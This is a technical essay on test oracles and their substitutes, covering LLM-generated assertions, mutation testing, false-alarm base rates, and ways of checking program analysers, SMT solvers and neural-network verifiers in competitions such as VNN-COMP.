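One function returns the numbers that two lists have in common, sorted and without repeats. For the lists 1, 1, 2 and 1, 4, the correct result is a single 1. The incorrect assertion required 1, 1 because it kept the repeat from the first list. It looked as if it handled repeats because it included a condition about numbers that appear once. Only 10% of the programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, whereas 92% of those who saw the correct one recognised that it was right.

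Suppose a model writes 100 assertions, of which 90 are correct. At the rates in this experiment, a programmer would keep about 67 of the correct ones and 5 of the 10 incorrect ones. The share of correct assertions would rise only from 90% to 93%, and the programmer would discard about 23 correct assertions.

Some assertions came with a comment describing them in plain English, but programmers who saw an accurate comment did no better than those who saw none. Comments that left out one of the assertion's conditions led to more mistakes than accurate comments did, and made programmers more confident than no comment did.

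In a follow-up, ten more programmers thought aloud as they judged five assertions each. They made 11 mistakes, seven of them in the 12 judgements that involved intuition. When programmers decided that an assertion was incorrect, they had usually worked through an example that it would wrongly reject. Most looked for such an example only after becoming suspicious, so a reviewer might do better by looking for one every time.

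### Writing the check or giving the verdict

A language model can write a check that another program runs, such as an assertion that isLeapYear must return false for 1900. It can also judge the output itself if the tester shows it what the function returned for 1900 and asks whether that is right. In Mughal and Bilal's review of 83 studies, the model wrote a check in 65, judged the output in 16, and validated an oracle that came from elsewhere in the other two.

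A person can read an assertion before anyone uses it. Rerunning it takes almost no effort and normally gives the same result on the same output. A human or model judge has to examine every output, and the verdict may change between runs or with the wording of the question. But a judge can assess outputs that are hard to write assertions for, such as a phone screen on which a button partly covers some text.

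Mughal and Bilal point out that "LLM as a judge" describes how a test reaches its verdict, but not why anyone should trust it. One tester might give the model the calendar rule and ask it to apply the rule to 1900. Another might ask the same question without the rule, so the answer depends on what the model learned in training. Only the first tester can compare the verdict with a written rule.

### Seven ways to defend a verdict

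The review therefore classifies oracles by what one would point to in defending a verdict. Suppose isLeapYear returns false for 1900 and the oracle accepts the answer. Here is what a tester could point to under each of the seven sources of authority:

| Source of authority | Defence of "false" for 1900 | Studies |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | the written rule excludes years that divide by 100 but not by 400 | 35 |
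| Existing code | the current code, or a test already written for it, gives false | 17 |
| The model's own knowledge | the model gave this answer from its training | 17 |
| Human criteria | a reviewer decided that the answer should be false | 7 |
| Other implementations | a separate calendar program also returns false | 5 |
| Earlier version | the previous release returned false | 2 |
| Implicit | the function finished without crashing | 0 |

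The last defence is the weakest, because it would apply equally well if the function had returned true. Researchers still look for crashes, despite the zero. Four studies used crashes or similar signals as a secondary source, and the review excluded studies in which a model only generated inputs and a crash detector determined whether the test passed.

Of the 35 studies that relied on a specification, 23 used one written in ordinary prose, such as code comments or a list of requirements. Models had to rely on information learned in training more often when testing software with a visual interface, probably because nobody had written down what the screen should look like.

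The counts give each study one main source, but most studies combined several. If secondary sources count too, existing code is a source in 31 studies instead of 17, and the model's own knowledge in 27. Some of the classifications were also debatable. For the studies found through the database search, two rounds of coding agreed on the main source about 83% of the time before the researchers resolved the differences.

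A verdict that is easy to defend isn't always more likely to be right. Mughal and Bilal say that their framework concerns the evidence behind a verdict, not measured error rates, and that a bad specification can be less reliable than a well-tested second program. A model's unsupported answer about whether 1900 was a leap year is very likely to be correct, because the rule appears in many texts. The same model could only guess at a company's unpublished refund policy. The two answers may sound equally certain, and the tester has nothing to check them against.

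### Checks that preserve the fault

A language model that treats existing code as correct can turn a fault into a requirement, just as a regression oracle does. Given a version of isLeapYear that checks only whether the year is divisible by 4, it may write an assertion that the function must return true for 1900.

This can happen even if the model doesn't copy the fault every time. Many systems run each new assertion and discard those that fail. If the program is faulty, they will discard a correct assertion about 1900 and keep an incorrect one. Discarding failed assertions makes sense only if someone already has good reason to believe that the program is correct.

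One experiment in *Can we find bugs using LLM-generated oracles?* (2024) similarly counts an assertion as correct if it runs successfully on the program under test, so an assertion that correctly exposes a fault would count as incorrect. Charoosaei and colleagues warn that judging tests by whether they pass and how much of the changed code they run rewards tests that enforce faulty behavior.

### Two experiments on real bugs

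Two experiments avoided this problem by using bugs that programmers had already repaired. The models saw the faulty code in one experiment and only a description of what the program should do in the other.

Bodicoat, Jahangirova and Terragni (2025), in *Understanding LLM-Driven Test Oracle Generation*, randomly chose 36 bugs from popular Java projects. For each bug, they took a test that failed on the faulty version and passed on the repaired one, and removed its assertions. They then asked either GPT-4o-mini or StarCoder, a model trained on code, to write new assertions, without mentioning that there was a bug. The model received the remaining test code alone, with the faulty method, or with the whole class containing that method. The researchers used several styles of prompt and made 2,160 attempts in total.

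An attempt succeeded only if the new assertions rejected the faulty version and accepted the repaired one. With the whole class, 53.6% of attempts succeeded, compared with 40.4% for the method and 40.7% for the test code alone. The reported rates also make it possible to work out what happened in the unsuccessful attempts with the whole class:

| Result | Share of attempts |
|---|---|
| rejected the faulty version and accepted the repaired one | 53.6% |
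| rejected both | 17.2% |
| accepted both | 4.5% |
| accepted the faulty version and rejected the repaired one | 0.9% |
| did not compile | 23.7% |

Giving models the whole class didn't make the results worse, so seeing faulty code doesn't always lead them to copy the fault. One of the bugs suggests why. A method was supposed to make an independent copy of a list of permitted web-page elements, but changes to the original also affected the copy. The comment above the faulty code described the method as making a "deep copy", meaning an independent one, so a model could work out the intended behaviour from the comment. Bodicoat and colleagues didn't try removing the comments, so their results don't show how much the comments helped.

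The setup also favoured the models, because every test used an input that exposed the bug. In practice, a tester doesn't know which inputs will expose a bug, and most tests run code that works. Of the assertions that compiled with the whole class, about 24% rejected the repaired version. If the same rate held for ordinary code, a tester who used 1,000 of them on a correct program would get about 240 false alarms. Bodicoat and colleagues didn't measure the rate for ordinary code, and they list this as a limitation.

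Ma and Eisty used ten bugs from a single Java library. They compared the faulty and repaired versions of each program and described the intended behaviour as a business requirement in everyday language. Five models received this requirement and the names and types they needed to write code that compiled. The models did not receive the program's code or any example inputs and outputs.

Ma and Eisty had each model write an oracle as Java code, then ran it on a set of test cases. They compared its results with those of a reference oracle they had written, and separately with those of the actual program. Average agreement with the reference ranged from 66% for Mistral-7B to 89% for DeepSeek-V3. Agreement with the program ranged from 64% to 86%. Every model did perfectly on a time-zone bug, but all struggled with one where the program had to choose a numeric type based on the number of digits.

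The two sets of percentages look comparable, but they measure different things:

| | Bodicoat and colleagues | Ma and Eisty |
|---|---|---|
| Bugs | 36 from popular Java projects | 10 from one Java library |
| What the model saw | test code, in some cases with the faulty method or class | a written requirement, names and types |
| Test inputs | known to expose the bug | chosen to cover the requirement |
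| What counted as success | rejecting the faulty version and accepting the repaired one | giving the same result as the reference or the program |
| Oracles that didn't compile | counted as failures | left out |

An oracle can agree with the correct answers on almost every input and still miss a bug. For example, an oracle for isLeapYear that checks only whether a year is divisible by 4 is right for 794 of the 800 years from 1601 to 2400, or over 99% of them. But it accepts every wrong answer from a program that omits the rule about centuries.

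Ma and Eisty's requirements were also unusually helpful because they wrote them after seeing how programmers had repaired each bug. This let them describe the behaviour that the original programmer had got wrong, which a requirement written before anyone had found the bug might not mention. They call their work a pilot study, and ten bugs from one library are too few to show how well the method works elsewhere.

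The experiments suggest giving a model as much information as possible about what the program is for. That can include the code, as long as the tester doesn't discard assertions merely because the current program fails them. The success rates are probably out of date, because GPT-4o-mini and StarCoder are far behind current models, and nearly a quarter of the attempts with the whole class failed only because the code didn't compile.

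### When one model's programs agree

A tester who has no second program can ask a model to write several and take their most common output as the expected one. Two of the studies in Mughal and Bilal's review did this. Mughal and Bilal consider it the weakest way of using other implementations. Comparing existing programs is better, and using an independently developed reference program is better still.

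Programs from one model are likely to contain the same mistakes because they come from the same training data. If the requirement is ambiguous, the model may also interpret it the same way each time. In an experiment covered earlier, voting among programs from a single model achieved only about a quarter of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

Writing more programs doesn't solve this. Suppose a model forgets the rule about centuries in 60% of the isLeapYear programs it writes. Voting then makes failure more likely, as in Eckhardt and Lee's model. With 101 programs, the majority is wrong about 1900 with a probability of about 98%, and adding more programs brings this closer to 100%. A large majority shows that the model usually gives this answer, which is good evidence only if the model is usually right about this kind of input.

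Voting does remove occasional mistakes. If only 10% of the model's programs omit the rule, a majority of three is wrong about 1900 just 2.8% of the time. But a tester who doesn't know the right answer can't tell which programs are faulty, and so can't work out from the votes alone whether the true figure is 10% or 60%. If the same model also wrote the program under test, that program may contain the same mistake as the majority and pass.

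Disagreement between programs is more informative than agreement. If some programs return true for 1900 and others return false, the tester can ask someone who knows the calendar rule which answer is correct. A person then has to judge only the inputs on which the programs differ.

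## How can a substitute for an oracle be tested?

To measure how many wrong outputs a check catches, a tester has to know which outputs are wrong, but a tester who always knew that wouldn't need the check. Soundness and completeness are defined in terms of the ground truth, which the tester usually doesn't have, so the definitions don't help.

A tester can evaluate a check that stands in for an oracle by trying it on cases with known answers. For isLeapYear, the tester can collect some outputs and use the calendar to determine which are correct. The share of correct outputs that the check rejects is its false alarm rate, and the share of wrong outputs that it accepts is its miss rate. For the galaxy simulation, the tester could use two bodies orbiting each other, because a formula gives their paths. Old bugs also provide test cases, since developers have both the faulty version and the repaired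 one.

When there are too few wrong outputs to test the substitute, a tester can create more by seeding faults in the program. If the original output was the only acceptable answer, any output that changes is wrong. The tester doesn't need to be able to calculate the right output, but does have to assume that the original program was correct and that the seeded faults resemble real ones.

The known answers may also be wrong. In *RTLReviewBench*, Mahmud (2026) had language models review code that describes hardware circuits. A circuit counted as faulty if it failed a simulation. Six of the 120 supposedly faulty circuits worked correctly and had failed only because of quirks in the simulation. These six accounted for half of the bugs the models seemed to have missed.

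### Mutation testing

Mutation testing seeds faults automatically:

1. Make one small change to the program, such as replacing "and" with "or". The changed program is called a mutant.
2. Run the tests on the mutant.
3. Count the mutant as detected if any test fails.
4. Go back to the original program and repeat with another change.
5. Divide the number of detected mutants by the total. The result is the mutation score.

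Suppose a programmer writes isLeapYear in Python as

```python
def isLeapYear(year):
    return year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)
```

where `%` gives the remainder after division. A tester makes five mutants, runs each on 1900, 2000, 2023 and 2024, and judges the outputs with three different oracles. One only notices crashes, one applies the rule that leap years divide by 4, and one compares each answer with a calendar.

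| Change | Wrong outputs | Crash | Divide by 4 | Calendar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| delete both rules about centuries | 1900 | missed | missed | detected |
| delete the exception for 400 | 2000 | missed | missed | detected |
| replace `and` with `or` | 1900, 2023 | missed | detected | detected |
| replace `year % 4 == 0` with `year % 4 != 0` | 2000, 2023, 2024 | missed | detected | detected |
| replace `year % 400 == 0` with `year % 400 != 0` | 1900, 2000 | missed | missed | detected |

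The inputs are the same every time, but the mutation scores are 0%, 40% and 100%.

*TOGLL* (2024) describes a similar comparison on 25 Java projects. The researchers made three copies of the same tests: one without assertions, one with assertions from the test generator EvoSuite, and one with assertions from a language model. The tests ran the changed code in 69,793 mutants. The copy with EvoSuite's assertions detected 15,985 of these mutants (23%), including 3,690 that the copy with the model's assertions missed.

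Some mutants are impossible to detect. Replacing `year % 100 != 0` with `year % 100 > 0` doesn't change the program's behavior, because a remainder in Python is never negative when the divisor is positive. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* (2026) cites estimates that 5–20% of mutants are equivalent to the original. Testers should leave them out of the total, but no program can identify them all.

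A test can also detect a mutant by accident, for instance when the change crashes the program before it reaches the assertion. *Beyond Coverage and Mutation* (2026) proposes measuring the assertions themselves by changing only the value that a test is supposed to check.

Mutation testing measures whether an oracle detects changes to a program, which is useful only if there is another reason to trust the original program. An oracle can get a high mutation score without being sound. For example, a regression oracle detects every mutant that gives a different output on the tested inputs, even if the original program's outputs are wrong.

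### Why the program, tests and oracle belong together

Staats and colleagues use a tiny program to show that the value of a set of tests depends on the oracle. At each step, the program receives a number and should return the number it received at the previous step, or 0 at the first step. By mistake, it doubles each number before storing it. The possible inputs are the 100 whole numbers from −49 to 50.

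One tester runs every possible one-step test. Another runs a single two-step test, chosen at random. They can use an oracle that sees only the output or one that also sees the stored number. The probability of detecting the fault is:

| | Output only | Output and stored number |
|---|---|---|
| All 100 one-step tests | 0 | 1 |
| One random two-step test | 0.99 | 0.9999 |

After one step, the program has returned only the initial 0, so the output is always right. The doubled number is already in memory, but the tester has to look there to find it. After two steps, the doubled number reaches the output, and the output-only oracle catches it unless the first input is 0.

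Which tests are better also depends on the program. If the program doubled the number when returning it instead of when storing it, looking at the stored number would give no advantage.

Staats and colleagues therefore treat mutation testing as a judgement on a set of tests $T$ and an oracle $o$ together. For a set of mutants $M$, the combination is adequate if

$$\forall m \in M,\ \exists t \in T: \neg o(t,m)$$

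The oracle must reject every mutant on at least one test. A weak oracle may need longer tests that carry an error through to the output, while a strong one may work with simpler tests. To compare two oracles fairly, a tester should keep the program, the mutants and the inputs the same. Mughal and Bilal found that researchers mostly score model-written oracles by how closely they resemble existing ones, which doesn't measure whether they catch faults.

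### How many alarms are real?

Even accurate estimates of a check's two error rates can mislead if wrong outputs are rare. Suppose a check catches 60% of wrong outputs and rejects 2% of correct ones, and one output in 500 is wrong. Out of 100,000 outputs:

| | Rejected | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong | 120 | 80 | 200 |
| Correct | 1,996 | 97,804 | 99,800 |
| Total | 2,116 | 97,884 | 100,000 |

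Only 120 of the 2,116 alarms are real, or about 6%. In general, if $p$ is the share of outputs that are wrong, $d$ the share of wrong outputs that the check catches, and $f$ the share of correct outputs that it rejects, then

$$P(\text{wrong} \mid \text{rejected}) = \frac{pd}{pd + (1-p)f}$$

A collection of test cases often contains as many wrong outputs as correct ones. At that proportion ($p = 0.5$), about 97% of the same check's alarms would be real, so a developer who had seen only that result would expect too few false alarms in practice.

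Catching more faults would hardly help, because even if the check caught every wrong output, only 9% of its alarms would be real. For half of its alarms to be real, its false alarm rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.12%. A tester would need to run the check on about 2,500 correct outputs without a false alarm to be 95% confident that the rate was below 0.12%.

Mahmud's results show how much the false alarm rate matters for language models. Claude Haiku 5.5 with extended thinking missed 3 of 114 faulty circuits and rejected 2 of 114 correct ones. If only one circuit in 500 were faulty, about 10% of the circuits it rejected would be faulty. That figure is imprecise because it relies on only two false alarms, and the actual false alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.2% to 6%. GPT-4.1, an older model, missed two faulty circuits but rejected 67 correct ones. At the same fault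 rate, about one in 300 of the circuits it rejected would be faulty.

A reviewer that rejects nearly everything will catch most bugs, so Mahmud examined the models' explanations. Llama 3.3 70B classified 74% of the faulty circuits as faulty but identified the actual defect in only 41%.

A check with many false alarms can still be worth using if someone can examine each alarm quickly. In the example with 100,000 outputs, the tester examines about 18 alarms for every wrong output found, compared with about 500 outputs without the check.

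### Comparing the substitutes

In their mapping study, Patel and Hierons tried to compare the main substitutes but could not rank them, because the experiments used different programs and faults and often measured different things.

Metamorphic testing had the most evidence and the widest range of results, with mutation scores from 5% to 100%. The results depend heavily on the choice of relations, and it is hard to tell beforehand which will work. One relation is stronger than another if every program that satisfies it on all inputs must also satisfy the other. In an experiment with nine relations and 16 faults, the weakest relation had the highest detection rate for 15 of the faults, and the strongest had the lowest for 13. The detection rate is the share of tests that reveal the fault, so a weaker relation can have a higher rate if the faulty program violates it on more of the inputs tested.

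The mapping study gives advice on second programs but no overall detection rate. One suggestion is to repeat all the tests after each repair. Suppose one fault makes both programs give the same wrong answer on inputs 1 to 5, and another fault could show up on inputs 5 and 6. At first, only input 6 reveals the other fault. Once a programmer repairs the shared fault in the program under test, input 5 can reveal the other fault too.

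Patel and Hierons found little evidence about how well assertions work. Researchers mostly combined them with other methods or used them as a standard of comparison, which assumes that they work reasonably well. *An Empirical Comparison between Direct and Indirect Test Result Checking Approaches* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2006) reports a controlled experiment in which metamorphic testing could reveal more faults than assertions.

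The mapping study calls the performance of statistical tests on a program's random outputs in one experiment "abysmal". The experimenters suspected they had looked at too few features of the output. Comparing variances detected more mutants than comparing averages, but each detected some that the other missed. In another experiment, however, looking at fewer features sometimes worked better.

Some testers train a machine-learning model to tell correct outputs from wrong ones. The choice of learning algorithm seems to matter little, but the choice of features matters a lot, and adding a feature can improve one kind of verdict (pass or fail) while making the other worse. The examples of correct outputs may come from a second program, and the wrong ones from mutants of it. The model can then learn the second program's faults as correct behaviour.

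The study's search ended in 2014, but Canedo cites a newer experiment on properties, which Ravi and Coblenz ran on 40 Python projects. Ordinary unit tests, which check specific examples, found 1,365 of the 1,610 mutants that either kind of test detected, and property-based tests found 467. But there were far fewer property-based tests, and each was roughly 50 times as effective as a unit test. Running the property-based tests for longer would not have closed the gap, since 96% of the mutants they found turned up within 350 inputs.

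In Canedo's own air traffic simulator, 12 sets of property-based tests detected only 3 of 366 mutants that the existing tests had missed. The existing tests detected 64 that the property-based tests missed.

### Do seeded faults predict real ones?

Just, Jalali and colleagues studied 357 faults that developers had repaired in five Java programs (*Are Mutants a Valid Substitute for Real Faults in Software Testing?*, 2014). For each fault, they checked whether adding a test that revealed it also increased the number of mutants detected. It did for 262 faults, or 73%.

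Another 32 faults would have required better rules for making mutants. For example, one programmer had searched for the first full stop in a name instead of the last, and a rule that swaps the two search functions could reproduce this mistake. The other 63 faults matched no obvious rule. In 37 of these, the algorithm itself was wrong, which a small change to a correct program rarely imitates. Another program tested whether either of two numbers was zero by checking whether their product was zero. The product of two tiny numbers can be so small that the computer rounds it to zero, so the check could wrongly find a zero.

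Just and colleagues also found that tests with higher mutation scores tended to detect more real faults. *Are Mutation Scores Correlated with Real Fault Detection?* (Papadakis, Shin and colleagues, 2018) showed that much of this was due to the number of tests, because a larger set finds more faults of every kind. Most correlations were between 0.35 and 0.75 for sets of different sizes, but only about 0.05 to 0.20 for sets of the same size.

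Test sets with the highest mutation scores still did better when Papadakis and colleagues compared the top 10% with random sets of the same size. Where the improvement was statistically significant, the chance of detecting a real fault rose by an average of 11 percentage points in one collection of faults and 46 in another. Only about 1% of mutants behaved much like the real fault in question, so most of the mutants counted in the score have little to do with that fault. Mutation testing is therefore better at showing where tests need improvement than at predicting how many real faults they will find.

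These studies evaluated inputs and oracles together. Mahmud's models received no test inputs and judged the code by reading it. On the same 42 circuits, 12 model setups missed 28 of 504 real bugs (5.6%) but only 9 of 504 seeded ones (1.8%). Mahmud suggests that a seeded bug often changes a single visible symbol, whereas the real bugs came from language models and were in code that looked right. An oracle that sees only outputs might not have this weakness.

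The gap was much larger for fuzzers. In *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs*, Bundt, Fasano and colleagues (2022) ran eight fuzzers for more than 80 years of processor time in total. In one version of a program that identifies file types, the fuzzers found all 72 seeded bugs but none of the four previously reported real bugs. Across all the programs, they found none of the 50 real bugs. The seeded bugs tended to lie close to code that the program runs on most inputs. A crash is easy to recognise whether the bug is seeded or real, so the gap came from how hard the bugs were to reach.

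In a study that Papadakis and colleagues cite, faults inserted by hand were much harder to detect than real ones. A detection rate for seeded faults can therefore be higher or lower than the rate for real faults, depending on who inserted them and how. Language models may produce more realistic faults. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* cites a real-fault detection rate 1.8 times as high for their mutants as for those made by fixed rules.

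### Keeping the cases from the tool's builder

Someone who knows the test cases can fit a tool to them, even without meaning to. A developer who knows that every seeded fault in isLeapYear affects 1900 could write a check that rejects a result of true for 1900 and accepts everything else. The check would catch all the seeded faults but miss a fault that affects only 2100.

A builder who knows how the cases were made can tailor a tool to them even if the individual cases are hidden. Many of the seeded bugs that Bundt and colleagues studied crashed the program when part of the input matched a particular constant. A fuzzer can find such bugs effectively by copying constants from the program and trying them as inputs, but this doesn't help much with other kinds of bugs. Bundt and colleagues warn that seeded bugs let developers "optimize for the benchmark".

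Using faults from more than one source helps. *GAssert* (2021) describes a tool that uses generated tests and mutants to find mistakes in an assertion, then searches for a better one. Starting from Daikon's assertions, the tool produced assertions with no false alarms and 40% fewer missed faults on average. According to Canedo, its developers used one mutation tool to improve the assertions and a different one to evaluate them, so that the tool could not score well only by learning one set of changes.

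Preferably, someone other than the check's author should choose the faults. Canedo tried each oracle on a hand-picked fault, but notes that such a fault shares the blind spots of the oracle's author. Seeing the tests can, however, help whoever seeds the faults. *Beyond Rule-Based Mutation Testing* reports that language models produced verified faults up to seven times as often when they could see the existing tests.

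The test cases must not reveal the answer. Mahmud removed file names and comments that hinted at it, and showed each model either the correct circuit or the faulty one, but not both.

Even a builder who sees only the final score can fit a tool to hidden cases. A tool that guesses at random whether each of ten outputs is right has about a 5% chance of getting at least eight correct. If the builder tries 20 such tools on the same cases, the chance that at least one does this well is about 68%. The builder would need fresh cases to find out that the best tool was only guessing.

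## Which substitutes work for verifiers?

A verifier tries to prove that a program or neural network has a stated property. The verifier is also a program, so it can have faults of its own, and its users rarely have an oracle for it.

Suppose a tester wants to know whether every year that isLeapYear reports as a leap year is divisible by 4. The verifier can return "property holds", meaning that no input violates the property. It can return a counterexample, such as 2023. Or it can return "unknown", usually because it ran out of time. Different tools have different names for these verdicts:

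| Tool | Property holds | Counterexample found | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program analyser | safe | unsafe | unknown |
| Neural-network verifier | verified | falsified | unknown or timeout |
| Logic solver searching for a counterexample | unsatisfiable | satisfiable | unknown |

Anyone can check a verifier's counterexample by running it. Suppose the verifier gives 2023 as a counterexample for isLeapYear. If the function returns true for 2023, the property is false, and if it returns false, the verifier made a mistake. But if the verifier reports only that the property holds, the tester has no particular input to run, and trying every input is usually impractical. A 28-by-28 image has 784 pixels, so even if each pixel could take only two values, there would be about $10^{236}$ possible images.

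A verifier's "holds" verdict is the hardest to check, and a mistake in it does the most damage. A false counterexample wastes somebody's time, but a false "holds", which developers call a soundness bug, can lead people to rely on a faulty system.

### How a verifier reaches "holds"

Take a tiny neural network with one input $x$ between −1 and 1:

$$f(x) = 1.5 - \max(0, x) - \max(0, -x)$$

The property is that $f(x)$ is always positive. Many verifiers start by bounding each part of the network. Each of the two maximums lies between 0 and 1, so $f(x)$ is at least −0.5. This bound is too weak to prove the property, so the verifier splits the problem into two cases. If $x$ is zero or more, the second maximum is 0 and $f(x)$ is at least 0.5. If $x$ is zero or less, the first maximum is 0 and the same bound holds. The two cases cover every input, so the property holds.

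A real network may need thousands of such cases, and one wrong limit can produce a false "holds". A partial oracle that takes little compute runs the network on some inputs and checks whether every intermediate value stays within the calculated limits. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, includes such a check. The check can prove that a limit is wrong, but only if a sampled input produces a value that exceeds it.

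### Comparing program analysers

A second tool can expose a false "holds" by finding a counterexample. Klinger, Christakis and Wüstholz (2018), in *Differentially Testing Soundness and Precision of Program Analyzers*, automated this comparison for tools that analyse C programs:

1. Take a program with no assertions.
2. Pick a place in it, an expression and a constant.
3. Insert an assertion that the expression never equals the constant there.
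4. Run all the analysers on the new program and compare their verdicts.

Nobody has to know beforehand whether the assertion can fail. Here is a simplified program with two of these assertions, which the researchers tested separately:

```c
int i = 0;
while (i < 100000) {
    assert(i != 13);
    i = i + 1;
}
assert(i != 10);
```

The first assertion fails when `i` reaches 13, but an analyser called SMACK returned "safe". To save time on competition programs, SMACK replaced large constants with small ones. Here it replaced 100,000 with 10, so `i` never reached 13 in the shortened loop. The same shortcut caused the opposite mistake on the second assertion. The original loop ends with `i` at 100,000, so the assertion can't fail, but SMACK reported that it could.

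Klinger and his co-authors generated 25,960 variants of 1,393 programs and ran six analysers on them. They found ten distinct problems in four of the tools, including soundness bugs and false warnings. They reported nine, and the tools' designers confirmed them all. SMACK's designers left a shortcut in place because it was intentional. Five of the six analysers had taken part in an annual verification competition, which had revealed none of these problems.

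A majority vote among analysers can be wrong. For one variant, CPAchecker correctly returned "safe", while three other tools returned "unsafe" because they modelled operations on individual bits too loosely. The researchers found no wrong majorities when at least four tools contradicted the suspect one.

They also gave some verdicts more weight than others. CBMC, one of the six, follows the program's possible runs up to a limit without approximating them. Any violation it reports is therefore real unless CBMC itself has a bug, so one such report outweighs any number of "safe" verdicts. The researchers drew no conclusion when CBMC returned "safe", because it may have stopped too early to find a violation.

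### Disagreements in the neural-network competition

Developers of neural-network verifiers compare their tools in an annual competition, VNN-COMP. A typical task is to show that a classifier gives the same answer for every image within a small distance of a given one. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report results for 13 tools. A correct verdict earns 10 points, an incorrect one costs 150, and "unknown" scores zero. If a tool's verdict is right with probability $p$, returning it pays only when

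$$10p - 150(1-p) > 0$$

so $p$ must be above 93.75%.

The organisers usually don't know the right answers. When tools disagree, the organisers run the counterexample. If it is valid, they penalise the tools that returned "holds", and if it isn't, they penalise the tool that submitted it. A false "holds" therefore earns 10 points if nobody finds a counterexample.

In 2023, a tool called Marabou returned "holds" for every task in a benchmark of vision transformers, a type of image-recognition network, and no other tool found a counterexample for any task. Marabou's results later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an outside solver it relied on.

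The 2026 competition included a vision-transformer benchmark from 2023, and ACT returned "holds" for all 200 tasks. The next best tool, α,β-CROWN, managed 123. Again nobody found a counterexample, so ACT received full marks. This may be a real advance, but the competition gives no way to tell. On another benchmark, ACT received penalties on seven of the eight tasks for which other tools found counterexamples. (A penalty can mean either a false "holds" or a missing or invalid counterexample.)

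NeuralSAT correctly settled 963 of 1,080 text-classification tasks, but 86 penalties brought its score on that benchmark down to −3,270 points. Vibecheck, which its developers describe as "vibe-coded", meaning that AI wrote the code, came second overall with no penalties. Its lack of penalties is good evidence that the other tools couldn't refute its answers, but weaker evidence that the answers were all correct, because the best tools all calculate bounds and split cases in broadly similar ways and may miss the same errors.

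Checking a counterexample by running it is complicated by the fact that computers round numbers. Earlier competitions accepted counterexamples that broke the task's limits by a small tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 0.0001 and the property is that the network's output is positive for every input between 0 and 1. If the network calculates $1.00005 - x$, the property holds. But an input of 1.0001 gives −0.00005, and the old rules could have counted that as a counterexample, so that "holds" and "violated" were both correct verdicts.

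In 2026 the organisers required a counterexample's input to meet the limits exactly, and they ran it in one fixed version of the software that calculates a network's output. If the output violated the property only when they allowed a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that submitted the counterexample still received its points, but the organisers didn't use it to penalise tools that had returned "holds".

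### Joining formulas with known answers

Many program analysers rely on SMT solvers, which decide whether any choice of values makes a logical formula true. To check a property, the analyser builds a formula that is true only for a counterexample. If the solver returns "unsatisfiable", the analyser reports that the property holds. A solver bug can therefore cause any tool that uses the solver to report wrongly that a property holds.

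Winterer, Zhang and Su (2020), in *Validating SMT Solvers via Semantic Fusion*, used metamorphic testing to produce difficult formulas whose answers the tester already knows. They start with two formulas that both have solutions, or two that both have none. For example, these two have solutions:

$$x > 0 \wedge x < 5 \qquad\qquad y > 10 \wedge y < 20$$

Introduce a new variable $z = x + y$. Then $x$ equals $z - y$, and $y$ equals $z - x$. Replace some occurrences of $x$ and $y$ accordingly, and join the formulas:

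$$x > 0 \;\wedge\; z - y < 5 \;\wedge\; y > 10 \;\wedge\; z - x < 20$$

This formula must have a solution, because any solutions $x$ and $y$ of the original formulas still work if $z = x + y$. For instance, if $x = 1$ and $y = 11$, then $z = 12$. A solver that returns "unsatisfiable" has a soundness bug.

Formulas without solutions need more care. Neither $x > 0 \wedge x < 0$ nor $y > 3 \wedge y < 2$ has one. But after a replacement, the first becomes $x > 0 \wedge z - y < 0$, which is true for $x = 1$, $y = 1$ and $z = 0$. The tester therefore has to add the definition of $z$ as a condition:

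$$\big((x > 0 \wedge z - y < 0) \vee (y > 3 \wedge z - x < 2)\big) \wedge z = x + y$$

Now $z - y$ has to equal $x$, so the contradictions return and the formula has no solution. Because "or" joins the two parts, the solver has to rule out both.

The method needs only one solver and can test both verdicts, but it relies on the tester being right about whether the original formulas are satisfiable. Among later papers, *Metamorphic Testing for Floating-Point Performance Issues in SMT Solvers* (2026) tests solvers for speed as well, and *Once4All* (2025) uses language models to write the programs that generate test formulas.

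Simple metamorphic relations also apply to neural-network verifiers. If a property holds for all changes of up to 0.5 to an image, it must also hold for all changes of up to 0.2. A verifier that returns "holds" for the larger range and a valid counterexample for the smaller one has produced contradictory results.

### Networks with planted answers

Another way to get a known answer is to build it into the network. Edoardo Manino of the University of Manchester did this for VNN-COMP by turning logic puzzles into networks. Each puzzle has up to 100 true-or-false variables and a list of conditions, such as "$x_1$ is true, or $x_2$ is false, or $x_3$ is true". If 1 stands for true and 0 for false, the only way to break this condition is $x_1 = 0$, $x_2 = 1$, $x_3 = 0$. One way to express it in a network is a unit that calculates

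$$\max(0,\; x_2 - x_1 - x_3)$$

For inputs of 0 and 1, this value is 1 if the condition fails and 0 otherwise. Other units detect inputs strictly between 0 and 1, such as 0.5, so that a verifier can't use those inputs as a solution. The network then has a counterexample exactly when the puzzle has a solution.

Half of the 100 puzzles have solutions. In 2026, four tools gave the right verdict on every puzzle, while SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one. The puzzle networks have a single layer of hidden units, so they leave many parts of a verifier untested.

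*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) hides counterexamples in more varied networks. Most verifiers first run a quick search for counterexamples, which starts from random inputs and repeatedly changes them to lower the score of the correct answer. If the search succeeds, the verifier never attempts a proof, and the test misses any bug in the proof step. The planted counterexamples therefore had to be hard for the search to find.

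To achieve this, the researchers trained each network towards two conflicting goals. It had to give a wrong answer on ten chosen inputs and the right answer on everything a search might find nearby. For each chosen input, they added a penalty to the training of

$$\max(0,\; s_{\text{right}} - s_{\text{wrong}} + 0.01)$$

where $s_{\text{right}}$ and $s_{\text{wrong}}$ are the scores of the right and wrong answers. The penalty disappears once the wrong answer leads by 0.01. A bigger lead would have made the counterexample easier to find. They also placed each counterexample near the edge of the permitted range, and kept training the network on the results of up to 300 recent searches, so that it didn't forget earlier ones.

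They then searched much harder than a verifier normally would, with 1,000 fresh starts of 5,000 steps each, and discarded every counterexample they found. Of the 260 they had planted in 26 networks, 206 remained. They mixed these tasks with others that had no planted counterexample, so that developers couldn't assume every property was false.

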